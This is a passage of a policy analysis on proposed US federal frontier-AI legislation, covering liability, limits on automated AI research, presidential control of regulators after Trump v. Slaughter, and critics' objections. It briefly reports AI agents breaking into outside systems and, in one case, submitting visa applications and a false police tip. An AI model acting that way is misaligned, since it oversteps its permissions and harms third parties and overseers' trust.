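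The port operator would mainly want to recover its losses. It could sue under ordinary law, but it would usually have to show that someone had been careless, and the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen the break-in. SAFE's liability rules would make the developer responsible for its model's unintended actions against third parties. The rules would also give the developer a financial reason to prevent break-ins too small for a regulator to pursue.

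Heron would therefore reach the public soonest under the FRONTIER Act, with a critical report on file. MONITOR and SAFE would both delay its release until its filters improved, but only SAFE would have government testers check it before the company's engineers began using it.

### SAFE's limits on automated research

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with AI that helps build its own successors, according to Hashim and colleagues. It would let CAISI require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs used to develop them, such as computing power. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Together, these powers would allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

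A limit on inputs would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities. An inspector can check how much computing power a company used, and perhaps how many AI agents worked on its research, but there is no agreed way to measure growth in capabilities. However, a limit on computing power would miss progress from better algorithms, which automated researchers might be especially good at finding.

The bill would allow, but not require, CAISI to set these limits. Officials who wanted American companies to move as fast as possible could choose not to set them.

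### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, that would be around September 1, 2028. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. The July FRONTIER Act set a faster schedule. If it were signed the same day, its first rules would be due by August 28, 2027, and its first company frameworks and audits by March 2028.

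A regulator needs time to hire evaluators, build secure places for them to work, propose rules and read public comments. Rushed standards could measure the wrong thing or fail in court. But an 18-month delay is long for this industry. In 2026 Anthropic judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate its research, and only nine months later it told investors that it had met a threshold for automated research.

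During the wait, the Secretary would have the power to stop a model but no published standard for deciding when to use it. Companies would face much the same uncertainty as in June 2026, although the power would come from a law that Congress wrote for the purpose. Congress could shorten the gap by starting some duties early, such as incident reports and access for government testers, which don't depend on a finished safety standard.

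### Prospects after the midterms

None of the three bills is likely to pass in the last weeks of 2026. Any bill that hasn't passed will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The next Congress looks more favorable because Democrats won both houses in November and will control the committees and the schedule. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to lead it. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists her six principles for legislation and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI.

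Democrats can't pass a law by themselves. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and Trump could veto one that passed. Maloy is the only Republican sponsor of any of the three bills. Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, who led the July FRONTIER Act, but he hasn't formally joined the revised version.

Trump might accept a bill, though perhaps not one of these. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He might prefer a law that let his Commerce Secretary block models over one that forced the Secretary to publish reasons and defend them in court.

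Preemption is the most obvious thing to trade for a federal regulator. Trump has tried to override state AI laws since 2025, and OpenAI wants a single federal rulebook. In a release from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who supported the July bill, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of state laws. The September Senate draft combined preemption with a power to block models, and a similar compromise may have a better chance of becoming law than any of the December bills. Its supporters would have to decide how much state protection to give up for a federal regulator, and would lose votes whatever they decided. Some Republicans dislike preemption too, as Roy's objection in June showed.

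## Whether a federal regulator can be independent of the president

All three December bills would put the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at any time. Until recently, Congress could instead have created an independent commission like the ones that oversee nuclear power and the stock market. The Supreme Court all but eliminated that option in June 2026. Congress can still restrict how an AI regulator makes its decisions, but it probably can't stop the president from firing the person who makes them.

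### How Congress made agencies independent

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has the usual design of an independent agency. Five commissioners run it by majority vote, and no more than three may come from one party. They serve seven-year terms, so a new president inherits most of them. The president appoints commissioners with the Senate's consent, but under the FTC's statute could fire one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", grounds that do not include disagreeing with the president.

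A regulator's independence also depends on its funding. The FTC needs Congress to approve its budget every year, and the White House can use the budget process to influence the agency. The Federal Reserve covers its own costs, mostly from interest on the bonds it holds, so Congress and the president can't cut its funding through the yearly budget.

The Supreme Court approved this kind of protection from firing in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, without accusing him of any misconduct. The Court had ruled in 1926 that presidents could fire executive officers at will, but it treated Humphrey differently because, in its view, the FTC mostly assisted Congress and the courts and used "no part of the executive power". Congress later created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

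### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. No president can carry out every law alone, so officers do it on the president's behalf. Roberts argued that the president must be able to fire them, because otherwise they would use presidential power without answering to the person voters elected to hold it. He also relied on a 1789 debate in which the First Congress accepted that presidents could remove department heads. The dissenters thought the First Congress had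 decided only that the president had a power of removal, not that later Congresses could never limit it.

Roberts wrote that the FTC uses executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in federal court. Any AI regulator that could enforce its decisions would do at least one of these.

The ruling also weakens the other features of an independent agency. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in dissent that a president can now cut a seven-year term short, or get around the party limit by firing everyone from the other party. She expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose authority helped make the nuclear industry's self-policing work, to be among the agencies that lose their independence.

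### The February 2025 order

Trump began bringing independent agencies under White House control 16 months before the ruling. In Executive Order 14215, signed on February 18, 2025, he told them to send their significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that has reviewed other agencies' rules since 1981. He also told his budget director to adjust their spending to fit his priorities, and barred their staff from taking legal positions that contradict his own or the attorney general's. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.

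Before *Slaughter*, a commissioner who ignored the order could have relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, but now the president can fire that commissioner. An AI commission outside the Commerce Department would therefore face much the same White House review as an office inside it.

### What the ruling leaves open

Roberts left some questions undecided, and a few of them bear on how Congress could design an AI regulator.

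On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection from removal without cause. The law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) notes that the exception is narrow, and that the Court didn't settle whether Trump can remove Governor Lisa Cook. An AI regulator couldn't claim the same exception, which depends on the Fed's role in monetary policy and its resemblance to two early national banks. It could still copy the Fed's methods. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would have a dedicated team examine each developer, much as the Fed supervises the largest banks.

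The Court also didn't decide how far Congress can protect "inferior officers", who work under another official whom the president appointed. The regulator in the July FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary for AI Security, might be one. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the department's other Under Secretaries need Senate confirmation. The summary mentions no fixed term or protection from removal, and an official who appoints someone can normally fire them too. Under the June draft, the Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director in the same way.

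Congress could protect the Under Secretary from being removed without cause, but courts might strike that protection down. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that before the ruling, the Court recognized such protection only for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking authority. An Under Secretary who writes the rules for a whole industry has policymaking authority.

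A body that only investigates and informs is a more promising possibility. Roberts wrote that Congress may still create independent agencies to help with its own work. Congress could, for example, have a body like the Government Accountability Office examine frontier models and publish its findings. The president can't fire that office's head, who serves a 15-year term. Such a body could announce that a model was dangerous, but it couldn't fine the developer or stop the release. Congress could give those powers to a separate regulator, but that regulator wouldn't be independent of the president.

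A self-regulatory organization like FINRA would also give the testers some independence from the president, because the president doesn't appoint its board. Nguyen and colleagues propose that a small group of intelligence officials help improve the tests, but the government would not write them. However, the president can now fire the leaders of the public agency that would supervise such an organization.

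In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies, but his MONITOR Act would still leave release approval to the Commerce Department.

### A regulator the president can switch off

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows how quickly a president can idle a regulator. Congress gave it a steady income from the Federal Reserve so that it wouldn't need yearly appropriations. But since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, the president has been able to fire its director at will. In February 2025 the bureau's new acting director, Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, told the staff to stop nearly all work and declined to draw the next quarter's funding.

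Fee funding for an AI regulator would have the same weakness. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for three years and also let it charge fees. Fees could keep the office open if Congress cut the rest of its budget, but they can't make an unwilling director spend the money.

Statutory deadlines put more pressure on an unwilling director, but only if somebody sues and shows that the delay harmed them. A developer that escaped a test has no reason to sue, and a member of the public would struggle to prove that a missed test injured them personally. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a suit by two states that wanted federal officials to arrest more immigrants, ruling that the states had no standing to sue over how vigorously the government enforced the law. Even when a judge enforces a deadline, the regulator can meet it by running a careless test.

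Congress also has to decide whether a developer may release a model if the regulator misses its deadline. If so, as in the proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology examined, a president could end the testing by leaving the testers' jobs vacant. Making the developer wait for approval would guard against this, but it would make it easier for a president to hurt a company by leaving its application undecided.

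Civil-service rules may not protect the testers either. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted in his concurrence that the administration had moved tens of thousands more federal jobs into a category without the usual protection from dismissal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees. An evaluator who reports that a favored company's model is dangerous might reasonably fear being fired.

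States are probably the best protection against an idle federal regulator, because a president can't fire California's attorney general. The July FRONTIER Act would have let state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and sue over violations, even if the federal office did nothing. But it wouldn't have let them license verifiers for the federal scheme or demand classified test results. Most attorneys general are also elected, and may have favorites and enemies of their own.

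### A regulator the president can turn on a company

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress describes the opposite danger, that without public rules officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting through one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, but the unexplained export controls on Anthropic had already raised the question of whether the government was acting on a grudge.

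Favoritism is harder when a regulator has to publish its criteria and give written reasons for its decisions. If it blocks only one of two models that got the same failing score on a hacking test, the blocked company can use the published criteria and reasons to challenge the decision in court. A judge can overturn a decision that treats like cases differently for no good reason. The protection is weaker for fines, because a company that broke a rule can seldom escape a penalty by showing that officials ignored a rival that broke it too. A president could also have the regulator write criteria that target one company, for example by setting a threshold that only that company's models cross.

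Court review does little for a company if rivals have already taken its customers. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a company would have had to request a hearing to challenge an emergency order. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would instead lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a judge to extend it, and they would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. But the order would stay in force for a limited time while the judge decided, and judges tend to defer to officials who cite secret intelligence.

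Reports to Congress would make abuse harder to hide. Under the July bill, Congress would have received every emergency order and, twice a year, a report on how the orders were used. Conner also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction, but Congress would need to pass a law, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes, which had let Congress cancel executive decisions without the president's signature.

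Gorsuch describes the result as a ratchet. Congress can hand over a power by a simple majority, but a president who wants to keep it can veto a bill to take it back, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. An expiry date avoids this problem because a president can't veto a law's expiry. ARI's whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, though opponents of regulation could also end it by blocking the renewal.

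An inspector general, who investigates a department from the inside, could ask why officials treated two companies differently and read the relevant files. But inspectors general can't reverse a decision, and presidents can fire them. Trump fired about 17 in one night in January 2025. A judge later ruled that he had broken a law requiring presidents to give advance notice and reasons for such firings, but didn't reinstate the inspectors general.

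Some protections for companies would make the regulator easier to disable. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could require a commission to act by supermajority, so that the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. Congress could also require a minimum number of members to be present. The National Labor Relations Board has such a minimum, and after Trump fired one of its members in January 2025, it had too few left to decide cases for most of the year.

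These safeguards would also apply only to the AI regulator. Gorsuch warns that a business out of favor might survive one agency's investigation and then face a hostile rule from another and a prosecution from a third, now that the president can direct them all. The measures against Anthropic came from the Commerce and Defense Departments, which were never independent, so an independent AI commission would not by itself have prevented them.

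### The case for presidential control

Supporters of *Slaughter* see the president's control over regulators as a democratic strength. Smith (2026), writing in the conservative *Daily Signal*, called *Humphrey's Executor* "long-discredited". Roberts argued that when officials answer to an elected president, voters know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". Voters can't vote out the commissioners of an independent agency, and few could name one.

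An agency that is independent of the president is still subject to politics. Roberts quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, now one of the dissenting justices, wrote that insulating an agency from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over it. Gorsuch added that Humphrey seems to have owed his job more to party loyalty than to expertise, and perhaps also to his ties to the lumber industry.

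The argument is especially strong for frontier AI because holding back a model can affect military plans, relations with allies and competition with China, which voters already expect the president to handle. An independent commission could delay a model the president considered vital to national defense, and voters would have no way to remove its members.

The dissenters answer that presidents already had plenty of influence over independent agencies, because they could name the chair, shape the budget and fire commissioners who did their jobs badly. Elections are also a crude check on a regulator, since voters judge a president on many issues and can't vote out a second-term president.

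Voters also need to know what officials did in order to hold them accountable, and they couldn't know when the White House kept its August framework secret. The FDA shows how much a published standard can help, even though the president can fire its commissioner at will. In the fall of 2020, Trump wanted a Covid vaccine before the election, and the White House held up an FDA guideline that asked manufacturers for about two months of safety data. On October 6 the FDA published the requirement anyway, in briefing papers for an advisory committee, and the White House stopped blocking the guideline the same day. Trump called the rules a "political hit job", but he didn't fire the commissioner, which he would have had to explain to voters four weeks before Election Day.

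## Objections to a statutory regulator, and the replies

Critics worry about who would control a federal regulator. Trump's advisers, libertarian think tanks and some academics also argue that it would protect large companies from competition, fall behind the technology, miss foreign models and slow the United States down in its race with China. Many of these arguments apply mainly to licensing, so their strength depends on what kind of regulator Congress creates.

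### Protecting the companies already in front

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still a White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner repeated the remark in May 2026. Anthropic can afford testers, auditors and lawyers. If the law requires them and a new rival can't pay for them, the law protects Anthropic whether or not it makes anyone safer.

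The academic paper *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) compares AI licensing to drug approval, where few companies can compete and one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at about $1.1 billion. That figure includes research, so regulation accounts for only part of it. Privacy law is a closer comparison. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a study that found 33% fewer new apps than expected in Europe after the EU's privacy regulation, the GDPR, took effect. It also cites an estimate that complying with California's privacy act cost businesses $55 billion.

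The GDPR applies even to a two-person app company, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would impose its expensive duties only on companies that are already large. A company with less than $50 million in revenue wouldn't need a compliance auditor, and one with less than $5 billion wouldn't need an independent verification organization (IVO). Both duties also depend on spending, with a threshold of $10 billion over three years for the IVO. If the IVO and the staff to deal with it cost $20 million a year, a company that had just reached that threshold would be paying 0.6% of its yearly development spending, which would keep out far fewer rivals than the cost of chips and electricity does.

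Parts of the industry also dislike the rules that supposedly favor it. The trade group NetChoice, whose members have included Google, Meta and Amazon, complained to the Washington Examiner in June that the draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.

Sparing small companies reduces safety. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, points out that a company must meet both the revenue and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $12 billion before selling anything would not count as "very large", and under the July text it wouldn't count as "large" either. King would put a company in the top tier if it met either test, which would close the gap without burdening small rivals.

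The objection is more serious for proposals that would license every frontier model, as Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* recommends. Each application would have a fixed cost, and a small developer would have fewer sales to cover it. A revenue threshold also can't stop the largest companies from influencing the standards, because they employ most of the people who know enough to write them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI published its blueprint for federal law in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. But the leading companies have at least as much influence without a statute. Six of them signed the Accord, and officials showed the August framework to a handful of companies while smaller laboratories had to guess what was in it.

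### Officials who know less than the companies

Crash tests work because engineers know how cars crash. Guha and colleagues argue that regulators can't write an equivalent test for a frontier model, because its developer doesn't build it for any particular task and nobody knows all its uses in advance. Developers also keep changing their models after release. Requiring a new license for every update would give the regulator more applications than it could handle, but if updates never required one, the license would soon describe an outdated version of the model.

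Another objection is that AI develops too quickly for regulatory review. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 2.8 years to review a drug between 1986 and 1992, and still took 10.1 months for standard applications in 2018. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 and began releasing its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September. A ten-month review starting at the limited preview in June would have delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 until spring 2027.

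A regulator can test a model for a short list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into networks or guiding someone through making a pathogen, without having to predict every use of it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so the government can do at least some of this work. The approach would miss dangers not on the list, however. Few people would have thought to test whether an agent would submit visa applications or a false police tip, as Anthropic's agents did.

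The FDA has also found a partial answer to the problem of updates. When it approves a medical device that uses AI, it can also approve a plan for future changes, which the maker can then carry out without applying again. An AI regulator could similarly allow any update that left a model's score on a hacking test below a set level. It is also encouraging that the FDA's drug reviews became faster after a 1992 law let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. But Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency saved some of the time by accepting less evidence.

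Whether a regulator could hire enough experts would depend largely on its funding. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the June draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorized $300 million for CAISI over three years and let it pay technical experts more than the usual federal limits. That $100 million a year would pay for 250 people at $400,000 each, roughly what Anthropic has advertised for some entry-level jobs, and leave nothing for computing power. That might be enough people to test models from a few developers, but it would be a small staff for placing evaluators inside all of them. Congress hasn't approved the money. Another House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI only about $20 million a year, enough for 50 people at the same salary. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that the June draft's rules would be "just words on paper" without federal workers to enforce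 them.

King proposes leaving technical judgments to IVOs, which could recruit former AI company engineers who would never take a government job. Congress would also avoid writing today's tests into law, which should help keep the rules from going out of date. But the government would still need officials with enough expertise to tell a careful IVO from a lax one.

Lack of knowledge is therefore a strong argument against licensing every model and update, but a much weaker one against incident reports, whistleblower protection, or inspections to check whether a company's filters were on, because these need fewer rare specialists.

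### Models that American law can't reach

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former Energy Department official, gives the most developed version of this objection in *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a paper for the Hoover Institution. He compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for enrichment plants, uranium and test explosions, but an AI model is a file that people can copy in seconds, the methods for making one are public, and the same data center can train a chatbot or forecast the weather. Koonin argues that regulators can supervise banks because a bank needs a charter and access to the central bank, but an AI company that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model for anyone to download.

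Koonin exaggerates how easy it is to hide a frontier model. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on rented computers. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the developer used 15 trillion tokens, training would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, one-sixteenth of the threshold in the state laws and the July FRONTIER Act. Training the models those laws cover requires far larger clusters, which use enough electricity to be conspicuous. A developer that moved abroad would still have to follow American law if it wanted American customers, since Congress can set conditions for selling to them. However, smaller models keep improving, so Koonin's example will become more realistic.

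Downloadable models are a bigger problem. Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3, 2026. The gap seems wider in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October.

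These gaps limit what an American regulator could achieve by holding back a model. If it blocked a model skilled at hacking for a year, attackers could probably download a foreign equivalent after about six months and remove any safeguards. A one-month delay would make more sense, because hospitals and banks could then use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses for several months before attackers could download anything comparable. Licensing can therefore give defenders time to prepare, but it can't stop a dangerous ability from eventually becoming available.

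The objection has little bearing on accidents inside American companies. The agents known to have broken into outside systems in 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all of which Congress can regulate. Koonin accepts this distinction and would require developers in the United States to keep detailed records of tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, as long as nobody pretended that this controlled AI worldwide.

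### Losing the race with China

Sacks has pressed this argument harder as Chinese models have improved. In June he put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it by regulating too much, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). A month later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in at least one comparison. In a post quoted by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centers and proposals for agencies to approve models, and added, "This is how you lose the AI race." The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* concluded that China "has nearly caught up", a stronger claim than Raschka's later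 estimate.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee until January, made a similar case on September 29. He blocked Mark Warner's bill for an AI Safety Board. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race with China, said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and wanted a role for "independent judges". But he also told the Senate that he was working on a bill about catastrophic risk with the Republican leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat.

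Some Democrats share the concern. In *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026), Sam Liccardo, who represents part of Silicon Valley, asks Congress to bring order to the administration's changing policies but warns that excessive regulation "would hand China the keys to the 21st century".

Koonin argues that the stakes might justify some risk, because a lead in AI helps a country gather intelligence, fight and plan, and because a democracy would obey an international limit openly while an authoritarian state could cheat. He calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

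How much a law would reduce the United States' lead in AI depends on what the law delays. If every model needed a 30-day review before release, a company could still work on its next model during the review. The delays wouldn't accumulate, so its tenth model would also come out 30 days late, not 300. The military could use each model while it was under review. The company would lose a month of early sales, and with them some money for research.

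A law that slowed development itself could shrink the American lead over China. If developers in both countries had been advancing at the same speed and the law slowed the Americans by 10%, they would lose 1.2 months of their lead every year, and a three-month lead would be gone in two and a half years. The China objection is therefore weak against audits and short reviews but serious against the limits on automated research that the SAFE AI Act would allow, unless China accepted similar limits.

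The United States could also lose its lead if model weights were stolen. A regulator that made developers protect their weights would help them stay ahead, and weight security was the 2023 promise that companies could show the least evidence of keeping. China also regulates its own developers, and since August 2023 it has required security assessments before companies offer many chatbots and similar services to the public. These assessments are largely about political content, so they do little for safety, but China's developers have still caught up to within months of American ones.

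In September, the Texas Republican Jodey Arrington argued at a public event that the United States should err on the side of AI innovation and that it needs to beat China. A former chief executive of the job site Indeed called the argument about China false (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*). Calling it false goes too far because the competition is real, but it is a much stronger objection to some rules than to others.

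### Too much caution

Regulators have a reason to be too careful. An official will face a congressional hearing for approving a product that kills people, but usually not for delaying one that would have saved people, because nobody can name the people it would have saved. In the case of AI, Koonin says the public could lose faster drug discovery, more accurate diagnosis, better weather forecasts and higher productivity.

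Critics' favorite example is nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in 1975, and no reactor went from first application to commercial operation under it until 2023, when a new unit started at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The company NuScale says it spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for certification, which then took the NRC about six years. Such caution can kill people, since power companies that don't build reactors may burn more coal.

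The NRC isn't to blame for all of this. American utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive. Vogtle's owners applied for a license in 2008 and received it in less than four years, but construction took another eleven. Reactors also became much safer during the NRC's first decades. Still, correcting an overcautious regulator can take half a century. Congress created the NRC in 1974 and waited until 2024 to tell it to rewrite its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear power.

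The bills differ in how much they risk the same problem. Under MONITOR, as under the NRC, the company must wait for officials to approve, so an official who is unsure can delay it by doing nothing. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the company could release its model unless officials acted, and any emergency order would expire unless they renewed it.

Caution is also hard to justify if the danger is imaginary. Sacks told CBS News in September that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Guha and colleagues recall a scare in 2010, when scientists made a cell with a synthetic genome. Congress held a hearing and commentators imagined amateurs building viruses at home, but no such disaster followed. In 2024, Guha and colleagues doubted that chatbots added much to the risk, and found that Wikipedia offered pointers on pandemics similar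 to those reported in an alarming study of chatbots.

That was a reasonable view of the models of 2024. Since then Mythos has found thousands of software vulnerabilities, agents have broken into real systems, and Anthropic has reported that its models might significantly help people trying to make new weapons. These developments don't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but they make the comparison with 2010 much weaker.

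### Speech and political favors

Because a language model produces text, the power to block one is more sensitive than the power to ground an airplane. The libertarian critic Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, fears that officials would use safety reviews to punish companies they dislike, and thinks the risk is especially high for a product that people use to express themselves. Without openly censoring anything, an official could leave a model's application undecided until the company changed how the model answered questions about the president. The worry has some basis, since in July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of political neutrality.

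The First Amendment would give companies some protection. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films. It ruled that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the film is not protected speech. It is not yet known whether courts would require similar safeguards for AI models. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but model weights are numbers that no human reads. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to rule that a chatbot's output was speech.

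A law would be safest if it dealt only with what a model can do. Officials can test whether a model writes working malware without judging the opinions in its output, but a rule against "misinformation" would require them to decide what is true. Even disclosure requirements can run into trouble in court. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled hate speech and similar material. A requirement to report tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons would probably have a better chance of surviving in court, because such a report is less like a political statement.

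These limits would help a company that went to court, but they would do less for one that quietly gave in because it had a launch the next week.

The same is true of favoritism in general, and the legal safeguards are imperfect now that the president can fire nearly any regulator. But the risk of government abuse already exists without a new agency. After the events of June, Londoño concluded that the informal controls were in some ways worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal agency would at least have to publish reasons and hear appeals. He asked Congress for a statutory system with clear criteria that apply only to significant risks. In November he argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) that only light rules were likely to survive Trump's veto.

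A critic of licensing who prefers a statute to the status quo is treating the fear of abuse as a reason to limit the government's power by law. That fear is still a good reason not to give the government a new power in addition to its existing ones. If Congress created a regulator but left officials free to use export controls for the same purpose, the government could act against a company in two ways instead of one.

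### Leaving it to the courts

Most critics want something in place of a regulator. One option is liability law, which makes companies pay for the harm they cause and lets them decide how to prevent it. No official has to approve anything, and the law doesn't go out of date when the models change. Liability can also work alongside other rules. The June draft kept state product liability law, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, and Senator Hawley wants both a liability law and mandatory testing.

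Lawsuits work well when the victim and cause of the harm are known and the defendant can pay. If an AI agent breaks into a business and stops work for a day, the owner knows what the damage cost and has good reason to sue. The lawsuit can also reveal the defendant's internal records. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules would make such cases easier to win.

Courts act too late for a catastrophe that kills thousands of people or costs more than the developer is worth. They may also never connect an attack to a model. If a terrorist downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on his own computer, no company would have a record of what he asked. Courts are slow even after an ordinary incident. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over testing failures that had become public in July, and a judgment could take years. A judge can quickly order a company to stop something dangerous,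 but only if someone outside the company knows about it and asks for the order.

### Using the laws and agencies that already exist

The government already regulates many uses of AI. The FDA cleared its first medical device with AI in 1995 and had authorized 950 by August 2024, according to Guha and colleagues. They argue that a single AI regulator might duplicate the work of such agencies without matching their expertise in their own fields. The Trump administration has taken a similar position on the states. Under its December 2025 order, states could continue to enforce "existing, generally applicable law", as the Cato Institute notes.

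Some harms are best stopped outside the AI company. Guha and colleagues suggest that controls on laboratories and their suppliers may do more to prevent biological weapons than controls on language models. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. That check works whichever model the customer used, including a Chinese one that no American regulator has examined. It isn't complete protection because, as Koonin warns, AI may help people design dangerous sequences that the screening databases don't cover. Hacking has no similar checkpoint, since an attacker doesn't have to order malware from a supplier.

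Existing law works best when AI is part of a product that an agency already oversees, or when a company deceives its customers. It is much less useful while a developer is training a model or using it internally, where many of the incidents of 2026 began. No agency is responsible for that stage, and the main hacking law requires proof that a person meant to break in.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that stretching old laws also makes matters worse over time. They say governments build up "regulatory debt" when they rely on laws written for other industries and purposes, much as programmers build up "technical debt" when each quick fix makes the next change harder. They want Congress to create a new expert agency. The controls on Anthropic are a good example of regulatory debt, because Commerce used an export law to deal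 with a jailbreak.

### Disclosure and nothing more

Congress could also require only that developers publish their safety plans, test results and incident reports. Developers would remain free to release models, and lawmakers would learn what stricter rules might need to cover. California has largely taken this approach.

Disclosure is useful when other people have time to act on it. Customers can avoid a company with poor security, insurers can raise its premiums, and an outside researcher may notice that the company skipped a test. Disclosure also creates a record that a court can use later. But Guha and colleagues warn that a law may demand information that nobody can collect, and that an agency needs technical staff to check what companies tell it. Disclosure therefore faces the same shortage of experts that makes critics doubt licensing.

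Disclosure comes too late when a model can cause harm before anyone acts on the report. A developer could truthfully report on Monday that its model was very good at breaking into hospitals' computers and release it on Tuesday, without breaking a law that required only disclosure. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, also asks whether transparency is enough for risks that are hard to foresee, since a company can't report a risk it hasn't thought to look for.

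Koonin opposes approval before release, but he sees merit in going beyond disclosure and supervising AI companies the way examiners supervise banks. Supervisors would have regular access to confidential records and the power to require a fix before a problem becomes a public crisis. Congress would have to pass a law granting that power.
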